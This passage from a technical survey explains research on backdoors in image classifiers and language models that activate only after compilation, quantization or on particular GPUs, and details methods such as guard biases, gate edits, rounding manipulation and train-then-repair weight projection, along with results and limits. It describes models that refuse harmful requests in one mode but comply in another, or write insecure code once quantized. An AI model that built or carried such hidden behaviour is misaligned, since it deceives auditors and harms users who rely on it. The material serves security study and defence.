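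A contributed optimization could change the graph, as ImpNet does, but a contributed backend would receive the network only after TVM had broken the graph up. Clifford and colleagues designed a backdoor for that stage with two threads that write to the same output. The second thread runs slower when the trigger is present, so it writes last and overwrites the correct answer. They couldn't get this to work because TVM's ahead-of-time mode turned the parallel threads into sequential steps.

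Apache TVM's current documentation describes a way for outside code generators to take over parts of the graph directly. That might give a contributed backend what it needs, but only if its part of the graph includes both the model's input and output.

### Altering models inside phone apps

A year before ImpNet, *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) showed that somebody who distributes finished models has at least one alternative to tampering with the compiler. The researchers altered models that developers had already shipped inside Android apps. They describe these models as compiled, but the files still contained a graph that a program could decode.

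Their tool extracts the graph and identifies the input and output nodes as those with no incoming or no outgoing connections. It then adds a detector and a conditional output much like ImpNet's, gives the new output node the old one's name, and repacks the graph into a model file. The attacker needs neither the training data nor any knowledge of how the original model works.

The detector is a small neural network with about 30,000 weights, trained in advance to recognize a physical object anywhere in a photograph. Li and colleagues tried three objects: an alert icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T and a face mask. They trained each detector by pasting distorted copies of five photos of the object into thousands of ordinary pictures. They then asked 30 people to take photos with and without the objects.

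Li and colleagues report a 93.5% attack success rate for the alert icon, but this figure is the detector's accuracy on all the photos, including those in which it correctly found nothing. The detector found the icon in 89.3% of the photos that contained it, which is the attack success rate as defined earlier. That rate was 73.2% for the face mask and 58.1% for the handwritten letter. The detector's false alarms reduced the accuracy of five standard image classifiers on clean images by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. The added delay was under two milliseconds.

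To find out how many real apps were vulnerable to the attack, Li and colleagues downloaded 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a model in one of two common formats. They replaced the models automatically, and 54 of the apps kept running normally. Of these, 21 had more than 100,000 downloads, and one was a payment app with more than 100 million. They got a traffic-sign app to classify a stop sign with a sticker as "no stopping". They submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, and it flagged none of them.

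The attack failed on the other 62 apps. Of these, 34 would not run after someone other than the developer had repackaged them. The tool could not decode the model in 18 apps, and in the remaining 10 the model took inputs the detector could not handle. Li and colleagues regard only the first obstacle as a real protection, since more programming could overcome the other two.

The survey measures how many apps would run with a replaced model. An attacker would still have to get the altered app onto someone's phone, intercept the model while the app downloads it, or use another, malicious app to overwrite the model. Li and colleagues tested only the first route, repackaging, and only on their own copies of the apps.

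Later researchers considered the added branch too conspicuous. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps, rebuilt some in trainable form, and retrained them with poisoned images. They report an average attack success rate 12.5% higher than DeepPayload's, with no change to the model's structure. However, this method puts the backdoor in the weights, as in BadNets, so an audit of the shipped model could in principle find it. *MalModel* (2024), which hides malware in the models of mobile apps, also acknowledges that the structure it adds is conspicuous.

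An attacker can backdoor a language model without even changing its graph. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel (2026) changed only the chat template, a small program packaged with the model that formats each conversation. The altered template inserted hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appeared.

### A quantizer that chooses how to round

A dishonest quantizer can plant a backdoor without adding any operations, by choosing whether to round each weight up or down. Some honest quantizers make the same kind of choice to find the least damaging rounding, so they don't always pick the nearest permitted value.

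A unit adds up a hundred inputs, each equal to 1, using weights spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.4, so the total is about 35. If the only permitted weights are 0.3 and 0.4, rounding to the nearest sends half of them down and half up, and the total stays at about 35. Rounding them all up gives 40. No weight has moved by more than one step, but the errors now add up instead of cancelling.

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents QuRA, an attack built on this principle. The victim gives a quantization tool a backdoor-free model and a small set of unlabeled sample inputs, which such tools commonly use for calibration. The tampered code adds a trigger to copies of the samples. For each weight, it estimates which rounding direction would push the triggered copies toward the attacker's chosen class and which would keep the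 clean samples accurate. It rounds in the shared direction when the two agree. When they conflict, it favors the backdoor for a small number of weights that matter much more to the backdoor than to accuracy, and rounds the rest to recover accuracy. The attack proceeds layer by layer, so the effect of the trigger builds up through the network.

The results depend strongly on the number of bits. The table shows accuracy on clean images and attack success rate for three image classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes.

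| Model | Bits | Accuracy, honest quantizer | Accuracy, QuRA | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 53.0% | 53.4% | 78.5% |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 50.2% | 51.1% | 89.9% |
| ViT | 4 | 67.5% | 73.2% | 99.96% |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 53.4% | 20.5% | 95.3% |
| VGG-16 | 8 | 50.7% | 41.1% | 98.5% |
| ViT | 8 | 73.7% | 74.7% | 98.1% |

At 4 bits, a user who measured accuracy would see nothing wrong and might even prefer the backdoored version. At 8 bits, the permitted values are closer together, so each rounding choice changes less, and QuRA had to lower ResNet-18's accuracy so much that any user would notice. ViT, which uses the transformer design common in language models, remained vulnerable at both settings. However, the trigger already made the unquantized ViT assign 31% of images to the attacker's class, which accounts for part of the attack's high success rate. On BERT at 4 bits,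 with the phrase "kidding me!" as the trigger, the attack succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time on six text tasks.

To use the image attack, the attacker needs the trigger pattern, which the tampered code computes from the victim's model. The code does this because a pattern that already pushes the model toward the chosen class relies less on rounding. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues left out this computation, the success rate on ResNet-18 with another image set, CIFAR-10, fell from 87.8% to 3.3%. A dishonest quantization service would have the pattern, but an outsider who had slipped code into an open-source tool would need a way to retrieve it or a different kind of trigger. A fixed phrase, as in the BERT tests, avoids the problem, and a trigger spread across the frequencies of an image had a success rate of 98.1% on the same ResNet-18.

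QuRA's backdoor is in the quantized weights, so an audit of the published weights cannot find it. Neural Cleanse, a scanner that looks for an unusually small pattern that sends images to one class, flagged seven of nine image models that QuRA had quantized at 4 bits. It flagged none after Chen, Zhang and colleagues adapted the trigger to evade it. They also suggest that a user who still has the original weights could compare them with the quantized ones for suspicious differences. That check would have to distinguish malicious rounding from that of an untampered quantizer that also does not always round to the nearest value.

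QuRA's attacker could be a dishonest service, an employee with access to the rounding code, or someone who publishes a package with a name similar to a popular one. Many users already depend on other people's conversions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Three groups that repackage other developers' models, often by quantizing them, accounted for over 22% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025. Among the most popular models, quantized versions rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

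These figures show that one compromised converter could reach many people, though nothing in them suggests that any of the groups has abused its position. The experiments cannot show how often an attacker gains that kind of control, because in each of them the researchers gave themselves control of the tool or the model file.

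## Experiments with an honest compiler and specially crafted weights

An attacker who cannot tamper with a compiler can still publish weights that an honest compiler turns into a backdoored program. This is difficult because compilation changes a network's numerical results only slightly, and in the ordinary classifiers that Chen and colleagues compiled, these deviations changed no predictions. The attacker therefore has to train the network so that a tiny deviation changes the prediction, either by crossing a threshold inside the network or by breaking a near-tie between the two highest scores on a chosen input.

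### A threshold between two nearly equal numbers

Chen and colleagues' attack, DcL-BD, relies on a threshold. The trigger is a small square patch in one corner of an image, which should have no effect before compilation but make the network choose the attacker's class afterward.

The attack splits the network at its first activation layer, typically a ReLU. M₁ is the part before this layer, M₂ is the rest, and C₁ is the compiled version of M₁. For any image, M₁ and C₁ produce almost the same outputs.

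The attacker first adjusts the colors of the patch until it produces larger totals in M₁ than any clean image does. The attacker must also separate the compiled network from the uncompiled one, and so looks for a guard bias V, which the network will subtract from a unit's total just before the ReLU. V must be lower than the total for triggered images in the compiled version, but higher than the total for triggered images in the uncompiled version and the totals for clean images in both.

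Suppose a unit's total is about 2 for clean images. For triggered images, it is 7.000000 before compilation and 7.000001 afterward. Subtracting V = 7.0000005 gives about −5 for clean images. For triggered images, it gives −0.0000005 in the uncompiled network and +0.0000005 in the compiled one. The ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so the unit is active only when the compiled network processes a triggered image.

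Such a narrow threshold would be useless if the total varied much between triggered images, but the early split probably prevents this. A filter in the first convolution takes input from only a few pixels, and where the patch covers all of them, the filter computes the same total regardless of the rest of the image. The compiled total also has to be the higher of the two. The attacker can't control that, but can search a layer's many units and needs only one that works.

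The ReLU does not enlarge the difference. It turns two nearly equal numbers into zero and a number slightly above zero, and M₂ has to turn that into a different class. The attacker trains M₂ on four goals at once, where x is a clean image and x + t is the same image with the patch:

- M₂(M₁(x) − V) gives the correct class.
- M₂(M₁(x + t) − V) gives the correct class.
- M₂(C₁(x) − V) gives the correct class.
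- M₂(C₁(x + t) − V) gives the attacker's class.

The training objective is the sum of the errors on these goals. Training needs gradients, which measure how each weight affects the error, and a compiled program usually cannot provide them. Chen and colleagues therefore run the compiled network only to record the output of C₁, which they feed into the uncompiled M₂. This works because the compiled and uncompiled versions of M₂ behave almost identically on the same input.

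### DcL-BD before and after compilation

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with between 0.65 million and 21 million weights. They used PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each on an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU, for a total of 36 combinations. Before compilation, the networks assigned images with the patch to the attacker's class about as often as expected by chance, which was roughly 10% of the time in networks with 10 classes and between 0.6% and 1.9% in networks with 100 or 200. After compilation, the attack success rate was above 99.8% in 32 combinations and about 97% in the other four, all with the same network.

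Comparing the two versions on clean images would not have exposed the attack, because their predictions matched on at least 99.9% of the images. The backdoored networks were up to three percentage points less accurate than ordinarily trained ones, but a user who has only the attacker's network may not know what accuracy to expect. Chen and colleagues also found nothing unusual when they ran scanners before compilation.

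To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed one at a time in tests on a small network with 10 classes. Without the guard bias, the patch worked 66% of the time both before and after compilation, making it an ordinary backdoor that an auditor could trigger at full precision. The same happened when they kept the guard bias but did not optimize the patch. When they did not train M₂, the network's accuracy fell to 38% and the attack stopped working.

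These results apply when the attacker has prepared the weights for the right compiler and hardware. The success rate varied when Chen and colleagues compiled the networks differently. In the best case, a network prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU was backdoored under every compiler and on both kinds of hardware. The backdoors in other networks transferred less well, since each setting produces its deviations in different units. Backdoors generally transferred better to CPUs than to GPUs.

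An attacker can also use this sensitivity to restrict the backdoor to one combination of compiler and hardware. Chen and colleagues prepared one network for PyTorch's compiler on a GPU and treated the five other settings as if they were uncompiled. The attack success rate was 99.8% in the chosen setting and 10.8%, or about chance, in the others. An auditor who tested this network after compiling it on a CPU would still have missed the backdoor.

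The attack also works on text. Chen and colleagues applied it to the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which they used to classify computer programs and Yelp reviews. The trigger for programs was an ordinary-looking comment about setting up the environment, and the trigger for reviews was an ordinary-looking sentence saying that the review was a personal opinion. After compilation, the success rate was 99% for both models on both tasks. Before compilation, it was 1% for programs and under 20% for reviews, almost the same as for models without a backdoor.

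### Enlarging the difference inside a language model

In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked seven language models larger and newer than BERT and RoBERTa. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 1 to 8 billion weights each. Such models often compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. This gives an attacker larger deviations to exploit than the 32-bit arithmetic used in most of the DcL-BD experiments.

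The trigger is a fixed word at the end of the prompt, and the attack edits a gate. Each layer of these models has a gate matrix, and each row of the matrix computes one number from the layer's internal state. A function called SiLU then pushes clearly negative numbers close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. For example, it turns −4 into −0.07 and 4 into 3.93. If the attacker can make a row's result negative in eager execution and positive after compilation, SiLU will suppress the signal in the first case and pass it on in the second.

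To find such a row, Wang and colleagues run a few hundred triggered prompts in both modes and record the internal states that reach the gate of one layer near the end of the model. Let μₑ be the average state in eager execution, μ꜀ the average state in the compiled model, and S a matrix that describes how much the states scatter around these averages. The attack uses the direction

v = S⁻¹(μ꜀ − μₑ).

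Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives more weight to consistent differences. Suppose compilation raises one number in the state by 0.02 on average, but that number varies by 1 from prompt to prompt, while another rises by only 0.01 but varies by 0.001. The second number is a much better sign that the model is running in compiled form. The attack takes the gate rows that already differ most between the modes and replaces them with an enlarged copy of v.

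Wang and colleagues then keep the edited rows fixed and train the later parts of the model on the same four goals as in DcL-BD: correct answers to clean prompts in both modes, correct answers to triggered prompts in eager execution, and the attacker's answer to triggered prompts after compilation. PyTorch's compiler can supply gradients during training, so they do not need an uncompiled stand-in for the compiler.

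The edit has no counterpart to the guard bias. It chooses a direction in which the two modes differ, but the formula doesn't force the results onto opposite sides of zero. The later training starts from whatever separation the edit produces, which may help explain why the results vary so much between models.

### Results on two-way decisions

Wang and colleagues used four tasks, each with two possible answers. The models had to judge whether a film review was positive, whether a medical treatment was safe, whether a robot should carry out an action, and which of two software tools an agent should use. In the last three tasks, the attacker wanted the harmful answer. In one example, the agent had to free up disk space, and the attacker wanted it to format the hard drive instead of running a cleanup program.

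They tested three ways of running the models: Inductor, CUDA Graphs (an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it), and INT8, which here means rounding the weights to 8 bits. Over the seven models and four tasks, the mean attack success rate was 85.1% under Inductor, 61.7% under CUDA Graphs and 95.4% under INT8. When they moved backdoored models to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, the mean was 55.3%.

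A success rate in a two-way task means little without a baseline, because a model answering at random would give the attacker's answer half the time. In the INT8 experiment, the models answered about 96% of triggered prompts correctly before quantization, so the harmful answers depended on the rounding. Rounding every weight to 8 bits presumably gives the gate a larger difference to detect than reordering additions does.

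The CUDA Graphs result is much weaker than it looks. The results for individual models and tasks average just under 60%, slightly less than the stated mean. More importantly, the models answered only 59% of triggered prompts correctly in eager execution. The trigger therefore produced the attacker's answer about 41% of the time before any optimization, and CUDA Graphs added less than 20 percentage points. Wang and colleagues explain that replaying a recorded sequence does not change the arithmetic. Any difference has to come from other changes PyTorch makes when it prepares a model for recording, and these seem to have helped the attack little. The figure for vLLM is also only slightly above 50%.

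Under Inductor, the edited gate made a clear difference for most models. On two of the tasks, Wang and colleagues compared their full method with ordinary fine-tuning toward the same goals. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's answer when the agent had to choose a tool.

| Model | Fine-tuning only, eager | Fine-tuning only, compiled | With gate edit, eager | With gate edit, compiled |
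|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 91% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 49% | 44% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39% | 53% | 25% | 63% |

Fine-tuning alone gave the Llama and Mistral models almost the same behavior in eager and compiled execution. Depending on the model, it produced an ordinary backdoor, a partial one or none. With the gate edit, compilation changed these three models' behavior substantially. But Llama 3.1 8B also gave the attacker's answer to 44% of triggered prompts in eager execution. An auditor who does not know the trigger would still miss the backdoor, but a scanner that searches for triggers at full precision could find it.

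The attack was least effective on Qwen3-8B. On the robot task, the trigger produced the harmful answer 43% of the time after compilation and 30% of the time before it. Fine-tuning alone did slightly better, at 51% and 29%. Averaged over all four tasks, the full method's success rate was 73.8% after compilation and 32.5% in eager execution. Wang and colleagues stopped training once the model met both aims on at least 90% of a sample of training prompts, so the backdoor only partly generalized to new prompts. Moving the trigger word from the end of the prompt to the beginning lowered the success rate to 57.8%, while putting the prompts in a chat format raised it to 82.5%.

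The backdoored models answered nearly all clean prompts correctly, but the test may have inflated some of this accuracy. Before any tampering, three of the seven models scored 0% on the robot task. That would be very unlikely if the robot should accept some actions and refuse others, so this test may consist mostly of actions the robot should refuse. A model could then get a perfect score by refusing everything. Each task had only 80 test prompts, and Wang and colleagues ran each setting once, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

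### Making two answers tie

An attacker can target a single input without a trigger if the model's two highest scores on that input nearly tie. In a second attack, Wang and colleagues attached small trainable matrices to the last three layers of a language model and adjusted them until the correct and harmful answers had nearly equal scores on one chosen prompt. After each adjustment, they ran the prompt in eager and compiled mode, and they stopped as soon as only the compiled model answered wrongly.

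This attack worked on all ten prompts tested in 13 of the 16 combinations of four models and four tasks, and on eight or nine in the rest. Its side effects were larger than those of the attack with the trigger word. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on film reviews fell from 100% to about 80%, and that of Llama 3.2 1B on choosing tools fell from 88% to 71%. A user who knew the original model's scores would probably notice the drop.

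The predicted class of an input near a tie can change without any attack. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) showed that variation in the order of additions across a GPU's parallel threads is enough to cause a misclassification of the same input. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, searched for such inputs deliberately. They left the model unchanged and altered images until two libraries for matrix arithmetic led to different classes. The search moved each image toward a different class under each library, which kept it close to the boundary between them.

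They compared six libraries, five for CPUs or Apple computers and one, cuBLAS, for Nvidia GPUs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the search succeeded for 27% to 44% of images when neither library was cuBLAS, and for every image when one of them was. This is because PyTorch used the same code for convolutions with every library except cuBLAS, so only the last layers of the network differed. With cuBLAS, the convolutions differed too. An attacker who can't change the model therefore depends on how much the results from the victim's two systems differ.

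### Backdoors that depend on the GPU

In their work on hardware-triggered backdoors, Möller and colleagues changed the model instead of the image. They imagine a company that develops and tests a model on one type of GPU and deploys it on another. The attacker knows both types and supplies the model. The attacker wants a chosen image to get the right label on the test machine and a wrong one in production. If the company later uses the test machine to investigate the mistake, it will find nothing wrong.

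The attacker first trains the network on a single GPU to bring its two highest scores for the chosen image close together, with penalties for misclassifying the image and for moving the weights far from their original values. This moves the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another, very close to the image. Both GPUs will usually still give the same answer at this point, because their deviations may be too small or push the scores in the same direction.

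The attacker then changes the deviations themselves. No gradient shows how to do this, so Möller and colleagues generate many slightly different versions of the network and test each one on both GPUs. They produce these versions in two ways:

- Permuting weights: The attacker changes the order of the units in a layer and moves each unit's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. The network is mathematically the same, but the next layer adds up its inputs in a different order, so the rounding errors change.
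- Flipping bits: The attacker flips a few of the binary digits that store the weights. This changes the network very slightly even in exact arithmetic, and it also changes the rounding errors.

If none of the versions produces different predictions on the two GPUs, the attacker moves the boundary again and repeats the search. On one type of network, moving the boundary alone succeeded in 56% of attempts. Adding only permutations raised the success rate to 90%, adding only bit flips raised it to 94%, and adding both raised it to 96%.

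Möller and colleagues tested three image classifiers on five GPU setups from Nvidia. Two of the setups used the same A100 chip, once in its normal mode and once in MIG mode, which divides it into several virtual GPUs. For each pair of setups, they attacked 100 randomly chosen images, one at a time. They also tried a harder version in which only one setup had to give the wrong label and the others the right one. The table shows attack success rates with 32-bit weights. Each figure for pairs is an average over all pairs that include that GPU.

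| GPU | ViT, pairs | ResNet-18, pairs | EfficientNet, pairs | ViT, one GPU only | ResNet-18, one GPU only | EfficientNet, one GPU only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 64% | 99% | 94% |
| A100 | 98% | 75% | 100% | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| A100 with MIG | 98% | 75% | 100% | 93% | not tested | 94% |
| A40 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 66% | 96% | 99% |

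The figures for ResNet-18 are 75% because every attempt failed on one pair, the two A100 setups. Their results on this network were identical down to the last bit, which left no deviation to exploit. Every attempt succeeded with each of the other three GPUs. EfficientNet's results differed between the two A100 setups, and the attack worked every time. Testing a model on the same type of chip as in production is therefore not always enough, because a change in how software divides up the chip can also activate a backdoor.

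Half of the backdoored networks kept at least 99.8% of the original performance. Preserving performance is easier here than in DcL-BD because the attack changes the answer for only one image. When Möller and colleagues targeted several unrelated images in the same network, the success rate fell with each addition. It stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack was no longer effective with five. Each image needs its own local shift in the boundary, and these shifts begin to conflict with one another and with the network's accuracy.

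An auditor who looks for layers that behave differently on different hardware may not find the backdoor. Möller and colleagues ran a network's early layers on one GPU and its later layers on another to find where the wrong label came from. In ViT, most of the difference between some pairs of GPUs arose in the first layer, while in the other two networks it built up gradually. They then repeated the attack on ViT, changing only the first layer. It still worked 95% of the time, even though that layer gives identical results on some pairs of GPUs. On those pairs, the altered weights moved the image to the decision boundary, and ordinary deviations in later, unaltered layers then changed the label.

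### What the attacker has to know

DcL-BD and the gate edit are the more general attacks, since one trigger works on many inputs. The attacks that rely on ties work only on inputs that the attacker selected before publishing the model. That is enough for someone who wants to get one forbidden image past a filter, and these attacks have no trigger pattern for an auditor to find.

All of these attackers need to know a lot about how the victim will run the model. Egashira and colleagues could calculate from a quantizer's rules which weights would round to the same value. Nobody has a comparable formula for the order of additions in a compiled program, so an attacker has to run the victim's compiler or GPU and measure what it does. The attack by Möller and colleagues requires both types of GPU. They processed one image at a time because grouping inputs into batches can change the order of additions,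 but a company that runs a model for many users would normally use batches.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no control over the victim's software. But they trained the backdoors against particular optimizations, and the drop to 55.3% on vLLM suggests that the attack succeeds much less often when the attacker guesses the victim's optimizations wrong. Two other settings of PyTorch's compiler, which were smaller mismatches, left the success rate on Qwen3-8B almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues did not test other compiler versions. An update that regrouped the additions could disable such a backdoor or, in principle, activate one on the auditor's machine.

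The evidence is strongest for small image classifiers, where compiled networks almost always did what the attacker wanted and uncompiled ones almost never did. Among language models, the attack worked almost perfectly on Mistral 7B in two tasks but poorly on Qwen3-8B, which is similar in size, so size alone does not explain the results. Wang and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion weights. They also caution that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts to process each piece of text, may behave differently.

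### From one decision to a written answer

Nearly all the experiments measure a single choice between fixed options. Even with the language models, Wang and colleagues compared the scores of two answer words and did not generate text. A chatbot or coding agent produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

This could help an attacker, because one changed word near the start can change the rest of the answer. It could also make the backdoor harder to hide, because the model would have to keep producing harmless text over hundreds of steps in eager execution, and the gate edit already leaked in many single decisions. An attack based on a tie has a further problem, because many programs pick each token partly at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. If two tokens have almost equal scores, such a program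 will pick each about equally often in both modes, so compilation will make hardly any difference.

Wang and colleagues give one example of free-text output, from a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that they trained to refuse a harmful request in eager execution and comply after compilation. The request was for a plan to break into a government database. The compiled model agreed and began to give a plan. The eager model apologized, said it could not help, then began to give a plan anyway. Wang and colleagues report that compilation "occasionally" made unsafe answers more frequent but give no rates, so it is unknown how often the two modes would still differ after the opening words.

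## Experiments with models that turn malicious when quantized

An attacker who publishes crafted weights can exploit an untampered quantizer more easily than an untampered compiler, because rounding changes the network more and its effects are easier to calculate in advance. Researchers demonstrated quantization attacks on small image classifiers in 2021 and have demonstrated them on generative language models since 2024.

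### Image classifiers in 2021

Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, imagined a model repository that scans every submission for backdoors. A malicious trainer uploads a full-size image classifier that passes the scan, and a developer downloads it and compresses it to fit on a phone. The developer measures the compressed model's accuracy but runs no security tests, trusting the repository's scan. As in BadNets, the trigger is a small pattern in the image, but it works only after compression. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most settings.

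Tian and colleagues attacked PyTorch's 8-bit quantization, which rounds both the weights and the results that pass between layers. To choose a range for those results, the quantizer runs the model on sample images that the developer supplies. The attacker cannot see these images, so the researchers considered both developers who take them from the model's training data and developers who use their own.

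Ordinary training does not produce such a large difference by accident. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, planted a standard BadNets backdoor in 40 small classifiers and quantized them. The attack success rate changed by only about 10 percentage points on average. To get a larger change, they turned a defensive technique around. In quantization-aware training, a developer simulates the rounding during training so that the network learns to tolerate it. Hong and colleagues used the same simulation to train the full-precision and quantized versions toward different answers. Their training objective adds up three errors:

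- the full-precision network's error on clean images, measured against the correct class
- the full-precision network's error on triggered images, also measured against the correct class
- the quantized network's error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's class

The last error has one term for each bit width that the attacker wants to cover. Rounding makes training difficult because a small change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Quantization-aware training avoids this by treating rounding as if it did nothing when computing gradients.

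The table shows how often the trigger, a white square in the corner of the image, produced the attacker's class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network that ignored the trigger would score about 10% there. On Tiny-ImageNet it would score about 0.5%.

| Network | Images | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
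| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG16 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | Tiny-ImageNet | 22.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

In most rows, even mild 8-bit rounding activated the backdoor. But two of the six networks also responded noticeably to the trigger at full precision, and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 did not change at 8 bits. Hong and colleagues used the same approach to ruin a model's overall accuracy. One ResNet18 classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before quantization and 10.0% afterward, which is no better than guessing.

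Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, also tried optimizing for both versions at once and judged it extremely unstable and ineffective. That is too harsh given the results in the table, though their unevenness lends it some support. The researchers instead began by training an ordinary backdoor, which is active with or without quantization. They then retrained the full-precision network to stop responding to the trigger, while limiting how far its weights could move so that the quantized version kept the backdoor. The attacker therefore has a working malicious model before beginning to hide the backdoor, so the two goals don't compete from the start.

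Ma and colleagues tested the attack on TensorFlow Lite, Google's framework for running models on phones and small devices, and on a test release of PyTorch Mobile. Across three kinds of network and three sets of images, the attack success rate after 8-bit quantization was close to 100%. TensorFlow Lite's integer arithmetic ran so slowly on an ordinary computer that one pass through the training data would have taken more than 83 hours, so they wrote an imitation of the quantizer that cut this to about two minutes. When they reported the attack to Google, the TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the software would not prevent it, because the weakness comes from quantizing a finished model, whichever program does it.

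### Training a behavior in and then out again

Egashira, Vero and colleagues adapted the two-step method to language models in 2024. They describe three stages because they count the calculation between the two steps as a separate stage.

1. Injection: The attacker fine-tunes a normal model on examples of the bad behavior, along with clean examples that keep it useful. The result is malicious both at full precision and after quantization.
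2. Calculation: The attacker quantizes this model and works out, for each weight, the interval of full-precision values that would round to the same result.
3. Repair: The attacker fine-tunes the full-precision model on good examples. After each training step, any weight that has left its interval moves back to the nearest end of it. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

The unit from the earlier rounding example, which fires when its total exceeds 0.2, shows how this works. The permitted values are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the scale is 1. Suppose injection raises the unit's weight to 0.30, and the bad behavior appears whenever the unit fires. The weight rounds to 1/3, so the unit fires before and after quantization. The repair may move the weight anywhere between 0 and 2/3. If it lowers the weight to 0.05, the unit stops firing at full precision, but 0.05 still rounds to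 1/3, so the unit fires again after quantization. If a training step pushes the weight to −0.02, the projection returns it to the edge of the interval. In a real model, the repair consists of a very large number of such shifts, most of them tiny.

The repair also has to leave alone the weights that quantizers skip, because changes to them would carry over to the quantized version and might repair that too. To prepare for several quantizers, the attacker calculates each weight's interval for each one and keeps the weight within the overlap. Egashira and colleagues targeted three at once: LLM.int8(), which stores most weights in 8 bits, and the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4.

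In the most striking experiment, the attacker wanted the quantized model to write insecure code. The table shows how often the models' code was free of the vulnerabilities tested.

| Model | Original | Attacked, full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% | 25.7% | 26.6% |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
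| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 22.2% |

At full precision, three of the four attacked models wrote safer code than the originals, because the repair stage trains them on secure examples. A user comparing security scores might therefore choose the attacker's model. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the attack after quantization either. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the original StarCoder-3b solved 20.2% and the attacked version quantized with LLM.int8() solved 19.8%.

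The security figures cover only the four kinds of Python vulnerability used in training, which an automatic checker looked for in situations designed to bring them out. A score of 2.8% therefore doesn't mean that 97% of all the code the model might write would be insecure.

The other two experiments had more modest results. One made the models refuse harmless requests and give a plausible excuse. Phi-2 and Gemma-2b did this for less than 1% of requests at full precision and for 23% to 39% after quantization. The other made the models mention McDonald's, which they did in 0.13% of answers at full precision. After quantization, the rate was 36% to 45% for Phi-2 and 66% to 75% for Gemma-2b. The attack also worked on Phi-3-mini, which its developers had trained to behave safely. It mentioned McDonald's in 0.27% of answers before quantization and in 72.3% under LLM.int8().

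In experiments on StarCoder-1b, the attack depended on the intervals. When Egashira and colleagues fine-tuned without projecting the weights into them, the repair also fixed the quantized models. With the projection, the gap in secure code between the full-precision model and its most secure quantized version was 53.2 percentage points, and the repair took 84 minutes. Adding a term that Ma and colleagues had used to keep the quantized model stable widened the gap to 56.9 points but lengthened the repair to more than 41 hours.

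### Why some models are easier to attack

The repair can succeed only if the intervals are wide enough to contain a well-behaved model. Their width is proportional to the scale, which for these quantizers is the largest absolute weight in the block. Suppose most weights in two blocks are near 0.05, but the largest is 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other. The intervals in the second block are twice as wide, so those smaller weights can move twice as far without changing the quantized model. A few unusually large weights therefore give the attacker more freedom to change the other weights in their blocks.

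Egashira and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Phi-2 with StarCoder-1b. Phi-2 has more large weights, and its intervals were almost twice as wide. Its largest gap in secure code was also wider, at 80.1 percentage points compared with 56.3 for StarCoder-1b. They suggest that developers could make models harder to attack by keeping weights small during training. Two models are weak evidence for this, especially since they also differ in size and training data. StarCoder-3b had a gap of 79.8 points, so unless its weights are also unusually spread out, some other factor affects the gap too.

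### GGUF and the loss of exact intervals

The quantizers in these experiments are simple, and many people use more elaborate ones. GGUF is a file format for programs such as llama.cpp and ollama, which run language models on home computers. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted over 70,000 models in the k-quants, GGUF's most popular family of formats, and that people had downloaded such models more than 100 million times.

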